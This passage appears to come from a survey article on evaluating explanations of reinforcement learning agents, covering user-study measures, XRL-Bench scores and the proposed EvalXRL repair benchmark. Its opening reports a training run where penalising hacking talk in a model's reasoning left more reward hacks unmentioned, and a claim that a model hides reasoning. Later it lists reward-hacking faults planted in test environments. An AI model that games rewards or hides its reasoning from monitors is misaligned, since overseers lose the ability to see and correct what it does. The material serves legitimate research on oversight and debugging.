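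Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, or earning a reward through a shortcut the designer didn't intend. In a small training run that was not part of any product, pressure against such shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

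If the 26% rise applies to the same hacks as these shares, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would rise from 11 to 46. A designer who counted only the hacks mentioned would see a slight improvement.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from one small run. Designers therefore have reason to avoid rewarding or penalising the text that serves as the view.

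A model may also write down less of its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does this. A comparison of agents should therefore check how much of each agent's reasoning appears in the text, because one model's explanation may be shorter than another's for reasons unrelated to how simple the decision was.

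### Five measures for people who debug agents

Researchers need a measure that works for all of these views. Gyevnar and Towers propose five for debugging, each based on what people can do after seeing an explanation:

| Measure | What people do | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next action or actions | Hard to set up with many or continuous actions, sometimes easy to guess, and says little about long tasks |
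| Overall goal | Choose the agent's goal from a list | Needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent is about to achieve | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Say what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time taken | Answer one of the other questions while the researcher times them | Very noisy |

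For the counterfactual measure, people might choose from a list of changes to the small world with the soldier and the villager, such as removing a skeleton or a bridge. The correct choice in the example is moving the villager three squares closer, which gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton.

Most of these measures are unsuitable for certain views. A view that displays the next action reveals the answer to the first question. A test about goals can't include a view that names the agent's goal, and a counterfactual explanation often contains the change that people have to find. Decision trees have an advantage on the counterfactual measure because a person can work through them by hand. Predicting sub-goals avoids these problems, but researchers would usually have to label the sub-goals themselves.

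Whether predicting an agent's next action is a reasonable task also depends on the kind of agent. It is reasonable when the agent picks one of four moves in a maze, but not when it sets the exact force on a robot's joint or picks the next token from many thousands. A researcher can offer a short list of possible actions, but the difficulty then depends on which wrong answers are on it. If one agent's list contains two nearly identical actions and another's doesn't, the accuracy figures are not comparable.

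Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation in every study, to show how well people can do by guessing or by noticing something obvious. They also recommend collecting ratings alongside the objective measures. People who are confident and wrong may be worse off than people who saw no explanation.

### Automatic scores that disagree

Studies with people are slow, so many researchers use scores that a computer can calculate. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers a standard set of environments, explanation methods and scores. Its methods all rate how important each part of the input is, so the benchmark can't compare a saliency map with reward bars or video clips.

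Four of the scores measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the agent's decision really depends on:

| Score | What the program does | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Replaces the most important inputs with zeros and counts how often the decision stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Does the same to the least important inputs | High |
| PGI | Adds a little noise to the most important inputs and measures how far the output moves | High |
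| PGU | Does the same to the least important inputs | Low |

The fifth, RIS, measures how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. The score is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, so lower is better.

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, AUM should be higher than AIM, and PGI should be higher than PGU. Here are the results of three of the seven methods on Cart Pole, in which a DQN agent balances a pole on a cart and receives only four numbers:

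| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |

According to the tests with zeros, TabularSHAP ranks the inputs very well and TabularLIME ranks them backwards. The tests with noise give the opposite result. Only integrated gradients, the method used on the CoinRun agent, passes both.

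One possible reason is that zero is a meaningful value in Cart Pole. An angle of zero means the pole is upright, so replacing the angle with zero gives the agent the reading for an upright pole instead of hiding the angle. Another possible reason is that TabularSHAP explains a set of decision trees trained to imitate the agent. If the trees and the agent's network respond differently to small changes, TabularSHAP can do badly on the noise tests even if it explains the trees perfectly.

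The scores have other weaknesses. Some methods give negative as well as positive importance, so Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs by both signed and absolute value and kept the better result. This gave those methods two attempts, while methods that produce only positive values, such as SARFA, effectively had one. In Pong, the AIM and AUM scores of all five methods lay between 0.11 and 0.17, so hiding the highest-ranked pixels had nearly the same effect as hiding the lowest-ranked ones.

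Stability doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A map that always highlighted the same corner of the screen would be stable but useless. A faithful map may also have to change suddenly, for instance when the paddle can no longer reach the ball.

XRL-Bench includes both value-based and actor-critic agents, but they play different games, so a difference in results could come from either the agent or the game. The only actor-critic agent plays a commercial basketball game, where it receives 520 numbers as input and chooses among 52 actions. The value-based agents, trained with DQN, play five simpler games. Researchers would have to train both kinds of agent on the same game to find out whether a method works better on one of them.

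Xiong and colleagues also describe a real fault that an explanation helped to find in a bot for the action game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. An expert player uses a special skill immediately after one basic attack, but the bot made two basic attacks before using it. The engineers first looked at a chart of what usually led the bot to use the skill, and the chart seemed sensible. They then examined the step with the unnecessary second attack and found that the bot had not used the skill mainly because an input marked it as unavailable.

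The input was wrong because of a bug in the game's interface. After an attack, the interface did not register the bot as standing on the ground, so it blocked the skill. Once the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert sequence. A designer watching from above might have tried changing the reward instead. This is only one case, chosen by the people who developed the method, but it shows that a view can lead engineers to a repair, which a fidelity score doesn't measure.

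### Scoring a view by the repair it leads to

Rachum and colleagues want repairing a faulty agent to become the standard test of an explanation method. In EvalXRL, the benchmark they proposed in August 2026, a language model that can write and run code takes the designer's place. It receives an agent with a planted fault and one explanation method, and must improve the agent's performance. It can use the method as often as its budget allows, run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent. A separate program that the model can't alter then tests the repaired agent.

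They suggest nine faults in three environments:

| Environment | Fault | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure grid | Clipped rewards | Large and small treasures look equally valuable in training |
| Treasure grid | Short-sightedness | A discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 |
| Treasure grid | Unbalanced rewards | The large treasure is worth 1.5 instead of 10 |
| Treasure grid | Reward hacking | A step penalty makes it pay to hover near small treasures |
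| Data centre cooling | New conditions | The agent trained on summer weather and runs in winter |
| Data centre cooling | Sensor drift | A thermometer reads 5 °C too high |
| Data centre cooling | Reward hacking | The agent keeps changing its settings to save energy in the short term, and breaks temperature limits |
| Traffic lights | New conditions | The agent trained on quiet roads and runs at rush hour |
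| Traffic lights | Reward hacking | The agent keeps switching the lights, which raises throughput per second and lengthens the queues |

All four faults in the treasure grid can lead an agent to settle for small treasures, so its path may not reveal which fault it has, as in the corridor with two treasures. The two faults involving new conditions don't come from errors in the code.

Each explanation method is compared with two controls. In the first, a coding model has no explanation method and works only from the code, the agent and the environment. In the second, called the "cheat oracle", the coding model is given a plain description of the fault. Its performance shows roughly how much any explanation could help.

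The repair score compares the repaired agent with the broken one and with a healthy one:

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

Suppose the broken agent earns 2, a healthy agent earns 10, and the broken agent earns 8 after the coding model repairs it using the method. The score is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. If the agent earns only 6 when the model repairs it without the method, the score is 0.5, so the method adds 0.25. If the score without the method is also 0.75, the method adds nothing, even if it looks informative.

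The main score is limited to between 0 and 1. A repair that makes the agent worse, say from 2 to 1, would give −0.125, which the program raises to 0. Rachum and colleagues will also report the original number, so that readers can tell a harmful repair from one that had no effect. They plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method, since results in reinforcement learning vary widely from run to run.

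### Three predictions and no results yet

One prediction is that no single method will be best for every fault. In an invented example, reward bars score 0.8 for a low discount factor and 0.3 for a drifting sensor, while saliency maps score 0.3 and 0.7. The bars have the slightly higher average, 0.55 against 0.50, so a designer with a sensor problem who relied on the average would choose the wrong view. If one method were best for every fault, researchers could just rank the methods.

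Rachum and colleagues also predict that even a coding model told what the fault is won't always reach a perfect score. It is easier to know that an agent was trained only on summer weather than to train one that copes with winter. The gap between this control's score and a perfect score would show how much of the difficulty comes from repairing the fault rather than finding it.

The most surprising prediction is that at least one method will do harm. It could do so by correctly reporting something about the agent that isn't the cause of the problem. For example, a saliency map might highlight the small treasure and lead the coding model to lower that treasure's reward, when the actual cause is the discount factor.

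Related work provides some evidence for this concern. Rachum and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, in which a language model had to predict another model's behaviour, and no explanation method improved its predictions compared with giving it no explanation. They also cite AuditBench, which found that tools that performed well when tested alone often failed to help an AI agent investigate a model. Neither benchmark tested reinforcement learning agents in games or control tasks.

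The paper presents a design but no results. Rachum and colleagues plan a pilot run and a second paper to test the predictions, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Designers therefore can't yet use EvalXRL to choose a view.

### Whether a coding model can stand in for a designer

A language model reads text and numbers, while a person looking at a heat map or a video can recognise a shape or a movement at once. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method may help a model but not a person. They think the reverse is less likely, and want to use the benchmark to filter out methods that fail.

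This is the least convincing part of the proposal. In the default set-up, which is also the simplest one considered, the coding model works through a command line and might receive a video clip as a list of positions and actions. People found clips by far the most helpful view in the goal identification test. Such a filter could reject a clip because the model can get the same information by running the agent itself, even though the clip would save a person hours.

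To check, they propose interviewing about 12 people with software experience and measuring how often their verdicts agree with the model's. That would be a useful start, but with nine faults and several methods, most pairings of fault and method would get very few human answers.

The way a researcher packages a method also affects its score. Each method comes with instructions, papers, code and examples, and better examples might raise the score without changing the method. Rachum and colleagues plan to publish every package and let a method's inventors submit their own. They also suggest testing each method with both a short package and a detailed one. If scores differed as much between packages as between methods, the ranking would mean little.

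The same problem exists in studies with people, as the hard-to-read charts of predicted rewards in the goal identification test showed.

Planted faults may also differ from those that designers encounter. Rachum and colleagues list several faults that their benchmark leaves out, including errors in data processing and software versions that differ between training and use. They could collect real bugs from software projects, but these often depend on project details that are hard to reproduce. The bug in the *Naraka* bot would make a good addition because it is easy to describe and engineers had to find it in practice.

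In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that people care about a benchmark result only because they expect it to carry over to some other problem, but researchers don't know how to convert benchmark results into clear claims about algorithms. Likewise, researchers can't tell whether a high repair score on nine planted faults carries over to real faults without comparing results on both.

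Some of the planted faults may be too easy for a coding model. A model that has read many such programs may immediately notice a discount factor of 0.3, which is a single number in the code. If the model already scores close to 1 without a method, no view can raise the score much, even one that would help a designer looking at the agent rather than the code. Rachum and colleagues plan to test whether models can name a fault from a description alone, and to add unfamiliar combinations of faults.

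A repair can also score well without anyone having found the cause, which the benchmark, by design, doesn't require. In the corridor, raising the large treasure's reward to 100 would earn a perfect score for the short-sighted agent, but this repair would fail if the treasure were one cell further away. Testing every repaired agent in a slightly altered environment would expose many repairs of this kind.

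Repeated use of a method may not always help. Rachum and colleagues point out that people with a fixed video summary began with more correct hypotheses than people with ASQ-IT, who gained their advantage only by checking theirs. They suggest limiting how often the coding model can use a method, even to a single use, to measure how much repeated use contributes.

### A crossed experiment with designers

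No published study has varied the view, the fault and the kind of agent together. The following design is an inference from the strengths and weaknesses of the studies above.

The participants would be people who train reinforcement learning agents. Each would examine four agents in the same environment, one after another, with a different view each time. Everyone would always have the overhead view, and for one of the four agents they would have nothing else:

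| Group | Low discount factor | Clipped rewards | Faulty sensor | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overhead only | Predicted rewards | Saliency map | Selected clips |
| 2 | Predicted rewards | Saliency map | Selected clips | Overhead only |
| 3 | Saliency map | Selected clips | Overhead only | Predicted rewards |
| 4 | Selected clips | Overhead only | Predicted rewards | Saliency map |

Each view would appear once with each fault, so an easy fault couldn't make one view look better than the others. The order of the four agents would vary within each group, because people improve with practice. The agent with no fault would reveal false alarms. Without it, a view that led people to report a fault in every agent would score well.

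The researchers would repeat the whole table with value-based agents, actor-critic agents and policy agents without a critic. Participants would have the same time and the same number of recorded episodes in every condition. In the overhead-only condition, they could also let the agent play on from any moment, since this takes a designer with a simulator almost no effort.

The agents would need to perform equally well, because people could spot the agent with the faulty sensor from its score if it scored half as much as the others. Researchers should not match the scores by stopping a healthy agent's training early, since that agent would not really be healthy. A better method is to choose recorded episodes in which all four agents do equally well, and to save the situations where the faults matter for the test afterwards. The results would then apply to faults that a designer can't see from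 the agent's score, such as the fault in the CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin.

Predicted rewards are hard to compare across kinds of agent because a policy without a critic doesn't produce any. The researchers could run every agent many times from each state and average the real rewards, which would give all three kinds of agent the same sort of chart. But these averages can leave out important information about what each agent predicts. With the true rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, both faulty agents in the corridor would have the same value in the starting cell, although their own estimates differ. The averages would also hide mistaken predictions, such as the tank's exaggerated expectation of harming its friends.

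It would be better to show each agent's own predictions where they exist, and to show the averages separately. For a policy without a critic, only the averages would be available, and this should be clearly noted in the results.

Participants would choose the cause from a list that includes "nothing is wrong", give their confidence and propose a repair. The researchers would make the repair, retrain the agent and calculate its repair score in the original environment and an altered one. They could also measure the faulty habit directly. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes and measures it with a function that turns a policy into a number. One such number is the share of episodes in which the agent stops at the small treasure. It means the same for every kind of agent, whatever its network calculates.

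The benefit of a view is its result minus the result for the overhead view alone, measured with the same fault and the same kind of agent. Averaging this benefit over all agents could mislead. If showing predicted rewards raised accuracy from 40% to 80% for value-based agents but left it at 40% for actor-critic agents, the average gain would be 20 points, which is not the gain for either kind.

Such a study would need many participants. With 48 people, each view would get 48 answers, and the margin of error on the difference between two views would be about 20 percentage points. For a single kind of agent, each view would get only 16 answers, and the margin would be about 35 points. Reducing that to 20 points for each kind of agent would require 144 people, compared with the 11 practitioners who took part in the test of reward functions.

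A coding model could reduce the cost by working through all 48 combinations of view, fault and agent many times before any person took part. The researchers could then concentrate on the combinations where the view made a large difference to the model. They should also include some where it made no difference, because otherwise they could not find out whether the model had missed something that people can see.
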